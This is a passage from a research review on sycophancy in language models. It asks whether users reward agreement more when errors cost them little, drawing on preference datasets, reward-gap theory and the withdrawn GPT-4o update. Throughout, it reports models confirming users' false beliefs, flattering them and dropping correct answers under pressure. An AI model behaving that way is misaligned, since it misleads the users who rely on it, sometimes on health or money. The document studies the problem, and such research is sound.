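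Conlon and Schwardmann didn't include an assistant that challenges people who have money at stake, so half of the comparison is missing. Their participants might have welcomed such an assistant, as the prediction implies, or disliked it as much as Naveed and Fain's participants did.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as sycophantic as users want. This would fit the earlier example, in which a person who faces moderate harm from an error prefers an answer that leaves her half convinced. But people could also tire of an assistant that always agrees, either because it tells them nothing new or because they begin to suspect flattery. These reasons would also apply when nothing was at stake.

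The studies also differ in how much people wanted a particular answer. Most people badly want to think they behaved well in a quarrel, but few care which of two abstract gambles is better. People could therefore prefer agreement more strongly about quarrels because it comforts them more, because they lose less by being wrong, or both. None of the researchers who measured approval first identified people who held a false belief about a matter of fact, which is the situation Ruth and Colin are in.

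### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could test the prediction by varying how much people lose by being wrong while keeping everything else the same. She would start with factual questions on which many people hold comforting false beliefs, such as whether crime rose under a president they dislike or how well they did on a test they just took. She would ask people what they believe, how sure they are and how pleased they would be to learn that they were right. She could use the last answer to measure how comforting each belief is, independently of the mistakes people make.

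Each person would then consult an assistant before giving a final answer. The researcher would randomize both whether a correct final answer is worth nothing, $1 or $20 and whether the assistant confirms the false belief, corrects it or hedges. The researcher would match the responses for length and warmth, because tone and agreement can have separate effects. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Sun and Wang in which agreement increased people's trust when it came without flattery. Some responses would include evidence that people could check.

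Like ordinary users, participants would rate the assistant before finding out whether it was right, and choose whether to keep it for the next question. They would then learn the result and rate it again. If they rated a response that confirmed their view much lower the second time, they had approved of it only because they didn't know it was wrong.

The main result would be the difference between people's ratings of confirming and correcting responses. The prediction is that people should rate confirming responses higher when there is no prize for a correct answer, and that this difference should shrink or reverse as the prize grows. If the difference changed only when the response included evidence or gentler wording, one of the rival accounts of users' ratings would fit better.

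Two more groups would help to explain any effect of the money. One would hear Prior and colleagues' appeal for accuracy instead of being paid. If the appeal changed people's ratings of the assistant as much as money did, their own financial stake could not be the whole explanation. In the other group, a wrong answer would take money from a stranger. People who cared only about their own money would still reward the assistant for confirming their views, while people who also cared about the stranger's loss would not.

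Testing whether higher stakes weaken users' preference for a supportive chatbot would take a large experiment. In Cheng and colleagues' third experiment, 800 people were enough to show that users rated the supportive chatbot about half a point higher. If raising the stakes halved that preference, a researcher would need about 4,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, judging by how much ratings varied in that experiment. She would need that many even with only two levels of stakes and two kinds of response. She could use fewer people if each answered several questions at different stakes, but participants might then guess what she was testing.

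## Whether preference data rewards agreement more when errors are cheap

Preference data allows a much larger but less controlled test of the prediction, with many thousands of recorded choices between answers. If users reward confirmation mainly when errors do them little harm, they should choose the more agreeable answer more often when a mistake is harmless than when it is dangerous.

### Early evidence that raters reward agreement

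Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model that predicts the worker's choice:

P(A is preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

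Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability.

Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of whether workers chose it. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and workers also favoured truthful answers.

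Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to choose between two responses to each of 266 misconceptions, a persuasive one that confirmed it and one that corrected it with an explanation. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They didn't hold these beliefs themselves and couldn't look anything up, so those who chose the false answer probably couldn't tell which was true, rather than wanting to protect a comforting belief.

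The reward model that Anthropic used for its assistant Claude 2 scored the persuasive false answer above a correction that gave no reasons for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

Later evidence suggests that raters reward a gentle manner more than endorsement. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used ELEPHANT, their set of measures of how far an assistant protects a user's self-image, to compare preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. They found that preferred answers offered more emotional comfort and used more tentative language. They found no difference in how often the answers accepted the assumptions behind the user's request, the measure closest to confirming a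 false belief.

### Measuring the agreement gap

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied HH-RLHF and two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then labelled each claim by how well the evidence supports it. For example, it should label "the Great Wall of China is visible from space" invalid and "turmeric cures arthritis" unsupported.

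The grader also scored each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation). Clarifying questions, neutral answers and answers that omit an important concern fall in between. The agreement gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower.

| Collection | Agreement gap (points) | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Equally agreeable | Pairs |
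|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

When two answers differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in the preference data used to train three open models, but concluded that most of those models' sycophancy came from earlier stages of training.

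A positive gap can be harmless, because users are often right. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the gap was over 14 points for true factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore also counted answers that agreed when they should have corrected or qualified the claim. In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the preferred answer did this, compared with 8.8% where only the other answer did. The difference was also about 2 points in HH-RLHF, but almost zero in Community Alignment.

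Raters also disliked answers that wrongly challenged the user. In Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer did this in 6.3% of pairs, and only the preferred answer did in 2.2%. Voters' aversion to unjustified correction was about twice as large as their preference for unjustified agreement. Some of the overall agreement gap probably reflects a reasonable wish not to be contradicted when one is right.

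### The split by stakes

The grader labels stakes by the likely harm if the assistant wrongly agrees. Low stakes means the mistake is minor or easy to reverse. Medium stakes includes some financial loss or friction with other people, and high stakes includes danger to health, a major financial loss or the reinforcement of a delusion. Ruth's $35 would probably count as low or medium.

| Collection | Agreement gap at low stakes | Agreement gap at high stakes | Change |
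|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 12.5 | 2.9 | −9.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 7.8 | 16.3 | +8.5 |
| Community Alignment | 1.0 | 1.8 | +0.8 |

The gap fell by three-quarters in HH-RLHF, as predicted. In Chatbot Arena it more than doubled, contrary to the prediction, and in Community Alignment it stayed near zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that stakes have no uniform effect across the collections.

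These figures cover true and false claims together, whereas the prediction is about false ones. The paper's appendix breaks the agreement gap down by whether the claim was true and how open the user was to criticism, but it doesn't break down the false claims by stakes. The proportion of true claims may change with the stakes. Suppose crowdworkers favoured agreement by 15 points when a claim was true and had no preference when it was false. If 80% of low-stakes claims were true but only 20% of high-stakes ones, the gap would fall from 12 points to 3, close to the result in HH-RLHF, even though the stakes didn't affect crowdworkers' preferences for either kind of claim.

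A change in the mix of claims could also explain the rise in Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points for false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, higher than for true factual claims. For the same kind of false claim, the gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So if high-stakes conversations contain more of these false claims, the gap could rise in one collection and fall in another.

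Users' attitudes to criticism may also matter. When a Chatbot Arena user made a true claim, the gap was 21.8 points if the user seemed to want validation and 13.4 points if the user invited criticism. When the claim was false and the user invited criticism, voters preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. People with serious problems may be more upset or more committed to a plan, and so less open to criticism. The gap would then rise with the stakes even if the stakes themselves had no effect.

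The figures for each level of stakes are also uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't report how many pairs each level had. If a collection had only 250 high-stakes pairs, the margin of error for that group would be about 9 points, roughly as large as the changes in the table. With 2,000 pairs, it would be about 3 points.

The grader is another source of uncertainty. Its judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched those of most human annotators in 92% of 299 test cases, but the researchers didn't check its stakes labels this way. When they had two other AI models grade the same pairs of answers, any two graders gave the same verdict (that one answer was more agreeable, or that the two were tied) for only 54% to 61% of pairs. The overall gap was positive in every collection with all three graders, but the researchers report the split by stakes for only one grader.

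A reanalysis could resolve some of this. The researchers already have labels for each claim's validity and stakes, so they could compare the agreement gap for false factual claims at low and high stakes, holding the user's openness to criticism constant. This would not show whether the people who chose the answers had anything to lose.

### What the raters themselves could lose

The grader's labels describe the stakes for the user in the conversation, which the rater may not share. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the HH-RLHF workers wrote their own messages, but they did so as paid work. A worker could ask about a lump she didn't have and choose the reassuring answer without being harmed if it was wrong. She may have had almost nothing to lose from an error, however high the labeled stakes.

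If so, what the workers themselves stood to lose from errors can't explain why the gap fell in HH-RLHF. They may have imagined a real patient and been more careful for her sake. Anthropic also told them that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest answers. This resembles the appeal for accuracy in Prior and colleagues' survey, which reduced partisan bias without giving respondents more to lose from errors. Workers may have taken the instruction more seriously when asking about health than about films.

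But the instruction did not make the workers check facts. Anthropic's researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and they found that workers often preferred answers with broken web addresses. A few workers' habits could also have strongly influenced the results, because at one stage about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data.

Another part of HH-RLHF could have produced the fall by itself. In roughly a quarter of the comparisons Anthropic collected, workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. A developer who wants a harmless assistant has to reverse these choices, so a refusal or a challenge will often count as the preferred answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe HH-RLHF only as choices of the more helpful answer, so they may have excluded this part. If they included it, it would supply many of the high-stakes conversations and shrink the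 gap at high stakes for a reason unrelated to what users like.

Chatbot Arena is the only one of the three collections in which many raters might have had a personal stake in the answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that a visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". Someone like Ruth could ask about a transfer she was about to make, while someone else could ask the same question only to compare the models, and no one could tell them apart from the record of votes.

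If many of the high-stakes visitors were asking about their own lives, the rise in the gap is evidence against the prediction. It would fit the account of wishful thinking in which people most want reassurance when the truth is frightening. It would also fit the account in which users don't know they are wrong, since visitors vote before they learn how following the advice would affect them.

Voters may also have chosen answers for reasons other than agreement. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also be clearer or more complete. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that voters' choices agreed well with expert raters' judgments, which suggests that voters do respond to quality. If the more agreeable models also gave better answers to serious questions, the gap would rise with the stakes even if voters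 had no preference for agreement.

In Community Alignment, people had less opportunity to reward agreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built this dataset for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by asking a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" and having annotators choose one. For example, if a user is struggling with a loss, one answer might offer religious comfort and another might say that healing takes time. These answers differ in outlook, but neither contradicts anything the user said.

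This helps explain why about 70% of the pairs in Community Alignment were equally agreeable. It doesn't fully explain the small gap, because people were almost evenly split even when the answers differed. The results also don't show that these annotators always resisted confirmation. Among the American annotators, the gap for false factual claims was 10.1 points. That figure is imprecise because it comes from 375 pairs from only about 125 choices, but it concerns the kind of claim Colin makes about crime.

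### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often choose an answer without preferring it, contrary to what this discussion has assumed so far. Their argument starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered because someone asked. Bullock and colleagues' respondents, who said "don't know" to nearly half of the questions when they were paid for that answer, seem to have been in a similar position.

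Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people score assistants' answers on a scale of about 100 points. One person rated an exchange in which "Hello" was followed by an offer of help three times, giving the reply 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, and in about 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They examined 44 cases in which the exchanges were identical but the scores differed by that much. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases, and in 14 had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time.

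Such ratings don't always cancel out. In another dataset, where people scored how harmful requests were, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could also push many raters in the same direction, though they have not yet tested this.

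Random choices would shrink the agreement gap. This could distort a comparison by stakes, because people may have fewer real preferences about trivial questions. Suppose Chatbot Arena voters who care about their choice favour agreement by 16 points at every level of stakes. If half of the voters click at random on trivial questions and nobody does on serious ones, the gap will be 8 points at low stakes and 16 at high stakes. Bhattacharjee's team found almost the same figures. The rise in Chatbot Arena could therefore come from voters paying more attention to serious questions rather than from a stronger wish for agreement.

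Nobody knows how many votes are random in this way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. Choosing between two answers may also be easier than giving a score out of 100. Chatbot Arena voters who have no preference can choose a tie, and Anthropic discarded the comparisons in which workers expressed only the weakest preference. But someone can report a strong preference and still choose differently the next day. To detect this, researchers would have to show some raters the same pair of answers twice and check whether they changed their minds more often when little was at stake.

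## How training turns a taste for agreement into model behaviour

Preference data affects an assistant only through training, which can magnify a slight taste for agreement, cancel it, or extend it to subjects where users never showed it. Shapira and colleagues trace such a taste mathematically from raters' choices to the reward model's scores to the assistant's answers.

### From choices to a reward gap

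Every answer an assistant might give to Colin's question about crime either confirms his belief or corrects it. The reward gap is the average reward for the confirming answers minus the average reward for the correcting ones. A positive gap means that the reward model scores confirming answers higher on average.

Developers usually assume that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, this chance is

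P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 0.5, A wins about 62% of the time, and if it is lower by 1, A wins about 27%. Training works backwards from the choices: if people pick A over B 62% of the time, the reward model learns to score A about 0.5 higher.

Most comparisons contain no information about whether raters favour agreement. If a rater sees two answers that both tell Colin crime rose and picks the better-written one, her choice trains the reward model on writing quality but not on whether to confirm or correct. Only a mixed pair, with one confirming and one correcting answer, can separate the average rewards of the two groups. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure raters' bias on mixed pairs alone. They calculate the log-odds that the confirming answer wins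 each pair, ln[P/(1 − P)], and average them over all the mixed pairs. If the reward model can reproduce people's choices exactly, this average equals the reward gap.

Chatbot Arena data allow a rough estimate of the reward gap. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 10.9% for preferred answers alone and 8.8% for rejected ones alone. If these were all mixed pairs about one typical false belief, the gap would be ln(10.9/8.8), or about 0.2.

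Averaging log-odds gives a lot of weight to lopsided results, so a few answers that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. Suppose nine in ten confirming answers to Ruth say only that her bank probably makes no charge, and these beat corrections 60% of the time. The tenth tells her to send the money at once without checking, and wins only 1% of the time. Confirming answers then win 54% of the comparisons, but their average log-odds are about −0.1, so the reward model scores confirmation lower. This weighting could protect users on dangerous subjects, provided that they recognise the danger when they choose between answers.

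Real reward models can't reproduce every choice raters make. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which raters favour agreement, with average log-odds of +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model gives agreement slightly less reward than disagreement, a gap of −0.07. They can guarantee a positive gap only when the raters' bias is large compared with the reward model's errors.

### From a reward gap to behaviour

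Shapira and colleagues study the ideal solution to the last step of training, which balances high rewards against drift from the original model. This solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The optimisation strength, β, is higher when the developer penalises drift less.

Let A be 1 for an answer that confirms the user's false belief and 0 for any other answer. Their main theorem gives the change in the share of confirming answers:

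Change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Z is the average weight of the original model's answers. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when confirming answers tend to have larger weights than the others. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when confirming answers have the larger weights on average among those the original model would have given. With just two kinds of answer, the formula becomes

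Change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original share of confirming answers, m₁ is their average weight, and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones.

When optimisation is weak, agreement rises if the reward gap is positive and falls if it is negative. Strong optimisation can reverse this, because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward and a few outstanding answers dominate. Suppose every confirming answer earns a reward of 1, while one correction in a hundred is explained well enough to earn 5 and the rest earn 0. The reward gap is 0.95 in favour of confirmation. If 30% of the original answers were confirming, an optimisation strength of 0.5 raises the share to about 39%. A strength of 2 cuts it to about 1%, because the assistant learns to give the outstanding correction almost every time.

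The factor p(1 − p) means that training has few confirming answers to reinforce in a model that nearly always gives the right answer. With a reward gap of 0.5 and an optimisation strength of 2, a model that starts at 30% agreement rises to 54%, but one that starts at 2% rises only to 5%. Shapira and colleagues say that being this confident in the right answer effectively eliminates the problem, but that is true only while optimisation is moderate. At a strength of 10, the same gap would take the second model from 2% to 75%.

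A model's rates of agreement on two subjects can therefore diverge even if users treat both subjects identically. An assistant that knows crime figures well but is vague about bank charges has more room to move towards agreeing with Ruth than with Colin. Anyone comparing subjects needs to know how often the model agreed on each before preference training.

### How often reward models favour agreement

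Shapira and colleagues then measured reward gaps in practice. They added a user's mistaken guess to general-knowledge questions, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In other versions, the user challenged the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with three publicly available reward models.

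The supportive answers earned a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar for all three reward models, although the largest had nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. The corrections did better on the other 60–70%, so optimisation should have made the assistant less sycophantic on those prompts.

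They checked this by having a separate language model write several answers to each prompt and selecting the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive reward gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

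The 30–40% figure may overstate or understate the effect of agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, so the supportive answers may also have been more encouraging or less hedged, and reward models may score those qualities highly. Some prompts also contained no real error, such as one in which the user suggests that the assistant's favourite colour is blue. Developers of commercial assistants often use much larger reward models, which may recognise errors better.

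The experiment also can't show whether reward gaps depend on stakes. Few people lose anything or gain comfort by being wrong about trivia. Confirming answers may have scored well because the reward models failed to detect that they were false.

### When the rater wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that confirm a user's belief. A rater may like an answer that is kind to the user even when she doesn't share the belief, or she may share it and think the confirming answer is true. People who rate answers to their own questions often hold the beliefs expressed in those questions. The researchers therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that training produces more sycophantic assistants when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers.

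If shared error is the main cause, letting users rate their own conversations should make the assistant agree with them more on every subject, including those where errors have consequences for them. Using independent raters would avoid this increase, but those raters would not have $35 of their own at risk to make them careful.

### A worked example with stakes

This example adds stakes to the theory, using invented numbers. The reward gap is v − s, the value of full confirmation to the user in the earlier example, and the comfort value v is 0.5. The gap is +0.5 on subjects where errors are harmless to the user (s = 0) and −1 where they are harmful (s = 1.5). The original model agrees with 30% of false beliefs on both kinds of subject, and the optimisation strength is 2.

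When errors are harmless to the user, correcting answers have a weight of 1 and confirming answers a weight of e^(2 × 0.5), or 2.72. The average weight Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7, or 1.52. Agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 24 percentage points, from 30% to 54%. By the same calculation, agreement falls to about 5% on subjects where errors harm the user.

This assumes that the reward model can distinguish the two kinds of subject. Suppose it can't, and 70% of the comparisons are about subjects where errors don't affect the user. Confirming answers win 62% of those comparisons and 27% of the rest, so they win 51.6% overall. The log-odds of 51.6% are about 0.07, so the reward model learns the same gap of +0.07 for every subject.

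| What the reward model learns | Reward gap | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells stakes apart, free errors | +0.5 | 30% | 54% |
| Tells stakes apart, costly errors | −1 | 30% | 5% |
| Blind to stakes, all errors | +0.07 | 30% | 33% |

With the blind reward model, Colin hears much less agreement than users like him reward, while Ruth hears far more than users like her reward. The assistant confirms a third of false beliefs like hers, although most users in her position would have chosen the correction. Users' approval has made the assistant slightly more sycophantic than it was, but it is equally sycophantic on both subjects.

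To stop training from increasing agreement, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that confirms a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero when that number is negative. In the example, it is 0.5 when errors cost users nothing and zero when they are costly. They prove that, of all assistants no more agreeable than the original model, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training. To apply it, the developer must be able to recognise both agreement and false beliefs. The penalty would keep the assistant's agreement with people like Colin at its original 30%, so it can't remove sycophancy the model already had.

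### Spillover between subjects

A real reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could learn that users treat bank fees and crime figures differently. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when raters reward agreement with many true claims, a model may learn a general link between agreement and reward, which would then apply to false claims too. In the same way, a tendency to agree learned on harmless subjects could spread to dangerous ones.

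Training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They trained five language models to imitate the new replies, then tested them on questions with checkable answers. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The increase was 4.9 points on trivia questions and 8.6 points on medical ones. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

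The warm style itself seems to have caused most of the harm. Nobody had trained these models to confirm falsehoods or change their medical answers. Nearly all of them did about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, the change in errors ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13.

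The researchers also added remarks about how much or how little was at stake. The warm models' disadvantage was 7.41 points with these remarks and 7.43 points on questions without any personal remarks. The 7.41 figure combines remarks about high and low stakes, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. The disadvantage grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad. A frightened patient might therefore get a worse answer from a warm model than someone merely curious about the same disease.

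The study makes it more plausible that an assistant trained to please people like Colin would also mislead people like Ruth. It doesn't show what users reward, because these models learned by imitation rather than from anyone's approval.

Spillover could also work in Colin's favour. Someone who wants a working program or the right dose of a drug has good reason to reject a wrong answer, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that such requests may supply much of the feedback. Developers also reward correct answers to mathematics problems directly. If the assistant learns from this training to be accurate in general, it may correct Colin too, although people like him never asked it to.

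In the worked example, a reward model that ignores stakes has a negative gap if fewer than about 65% of the comparisons concern errors that have no consequences for the user. Training then reduces agreement on every subject, including crime. When such errors make up 30% of the comparisons, agreement falls from 30% to about 13% on each subject.

Evidence that accuracy spreads this way is mixed. Yang and colleagues tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In one test, the model answered a question and a simulated user then insisted on a false alternative, sometimes citing an invented study. The finished versions of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 25% of exchanges on school mathematics. On medical questions, SmolLM3 switched in 80% and Tülu 3 in 72%. OLMo 3 switched in 61% of the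 mathematics exchanges and 82% of the medical ones.

The models' firmness about mathematics did not fully carry over to medicine, even though a wrong medical answer is usually more dangerous than a wrong answer to a school exercise. The difference therefore isn't explained by the stakes. It may depend on how easily a model can check its answer, since it can redo a sum but can't examine a patient.

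The last stage of OLMo 3's training rewarded answers that a computer can check. During that stage, the model's rate of agreement with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and AI research rose from 82% to 93.5%. Rewarding correct answers didn't make the model more likely to disagree with users. Opinions need not be false, though, so the increase doesn't show that it confirmed more errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

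The best-known case of user approval making a commercial assistant more sycophantic is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The company released it to all users on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it had decided that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

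In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal rewards sycophantic answers 0.3 less than other answers, and users' clicks reward them 0.5 more. If clicks make up 10% of the total reward, sycophantic answers score 0.22 lower overall and training reduces sycophancy. If clicks make up half, sycophantic answers score 0.1 higher and training increases it. The effect reverses when clicks make up about 38% of the reward. A developer can therefore raise the weight on clicks several times without seeing a problem, and then find that another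 small increase makes training favour sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests didn't reveal the problem in time. A small group of users tried the new model before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reaction. Like Ruth, those users reacted to the answers before any harm from them could show.

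The update's sycophancy extended to subjects where agreement could hurt users. OpenAI says that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and it describes risks to mental health. This looks more like a general tendency to agree than one limited to harmless subjects. But OpenAI hasn't published rates of sycophancy by subject or shown how the update would have behaved without the thumbs-up reward, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can contribute to sycophancy, but weaker evidence about where sycophancy appears.

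### When the judge is an AI

Approval can also come from an AI judge that grades answers by a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics can teach sycophancy. They searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

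The researchers also wrote an opposite rubric for each value. They then trained 40 copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, each with an AI judge that followed one of the rubrics. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained on the opposite rubrics. The overall difference was 2.95 percentage points. It went in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points.

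The difference grew steadily, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500. Under the covariance theorem, we would expect this from a small reward gap as optimisation increases. The difference was still growing when training stopped, so 1.7 points is not an upper limit.

The effect is still small, even though the researchers picked the rubrics to produce it. A copy trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases, only 2 points less than the copies trained to be supportive and harmonious. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. Errors also had no consequences for the judges, which had no comforting beliefs to protect, so their preferences could reflect users' stakes only if the rubric mentioned them. The test questions all had medium or high stakes, so they didn't cover beliefs like Colin's.

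### Sycophancy before preference training

The most serious objection to the prediction is that most sycophancy may not come from preference training. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in their three open models after every stage of training: the base model that predicts text, the model trained to imitate good answers, the model after preference training, and the finished version. They tested whether each model gives up correct answers, whether it agrees with users' opinions, and, using ELEPHANT, how far it protects a user's self-image. The table gives the sycophancy rates in per cent.

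| Test | Model | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
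| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the rate before preference training was at least 92% of the rate just after it and at least 85% of the finished model's rate. Preference training raised the rate in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The theory that users' approval creates sycophancy from nothing can't explain these figures.

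Some of the small increases are larger than they look, because a rate that is already high has little room to rise. Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions rose 7 points during preference training, from 84.8% to 92.0%, which cut the share of answers that disagreed almost in half.

Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. The imitation data produced it about as strongly as the preference data, and the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many imitation examples. This part of the study is less convincing than the tests, because the measure may partly detect a pleasant tone. One of the highest-scoring datasets contains arithmetic problems, including one about Mr. Johnson taking his three children to a swimming pool,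 and the researchers note that high-scoring datasets tend to include named people and cheerful words.

The results also don't show where the sycophancy in the imitation data came from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading AI models wrote a large part of that data, and those models had already been through preference training. The tastes users expressed when rating one company's assistant could therefore pass to another developer's model through the examples it imitates.

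The models' answers to requests for advice fit this idea. People who replied to such requests offered emotional validation 19% of the time. The base models, which had learned mostly from ordinary text, did so in 22–30% of their answers, or 37–47% counting only coherent ones. After imitation training, the models did so in 65–84%. Such a jump might come from examples written by eager assistants or from developers' own taste in examples, but is unlikely to come from ordinary human writing. Yang and colleagues think developers' choices deserve more of the blame than users do.

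The three models are also an imperfect test of how user approval affects a model, because users may have had little part in making their preference data. One of SmolLM3's two preference datasets is named after a large and a small version of the AI model Qwen, which suggests that it pairs those models' answers and that no user chose between them. None of the three models has more than 8 billion parameters, so commercial assistants may respond differently.

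More importantly, the prediction is about a difference between topics, which an average can hide. In the worked example, training raises agreement from 30% to 54% on errors that are harmless to the user and lowers it from 30% to 5% on harmful ones. If the test had equal numbers of each, average agreement would still be about 30%, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that preference training had no effect.

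During preference training, the rate at which OLMo 3 gave up correct answers rose from 46.9% to 53.5% in mathematics and fell from 86.7% to 82.2% in medicine. One would expect this difference if raters were more careful about medicine. But both rates fell in the other two models, more in mathematics for SmolLM3 and more in medicine for Tülu 3. Because the rates moved in opposite directions in only one of the three models, the pattern could easily be an accident of the data.

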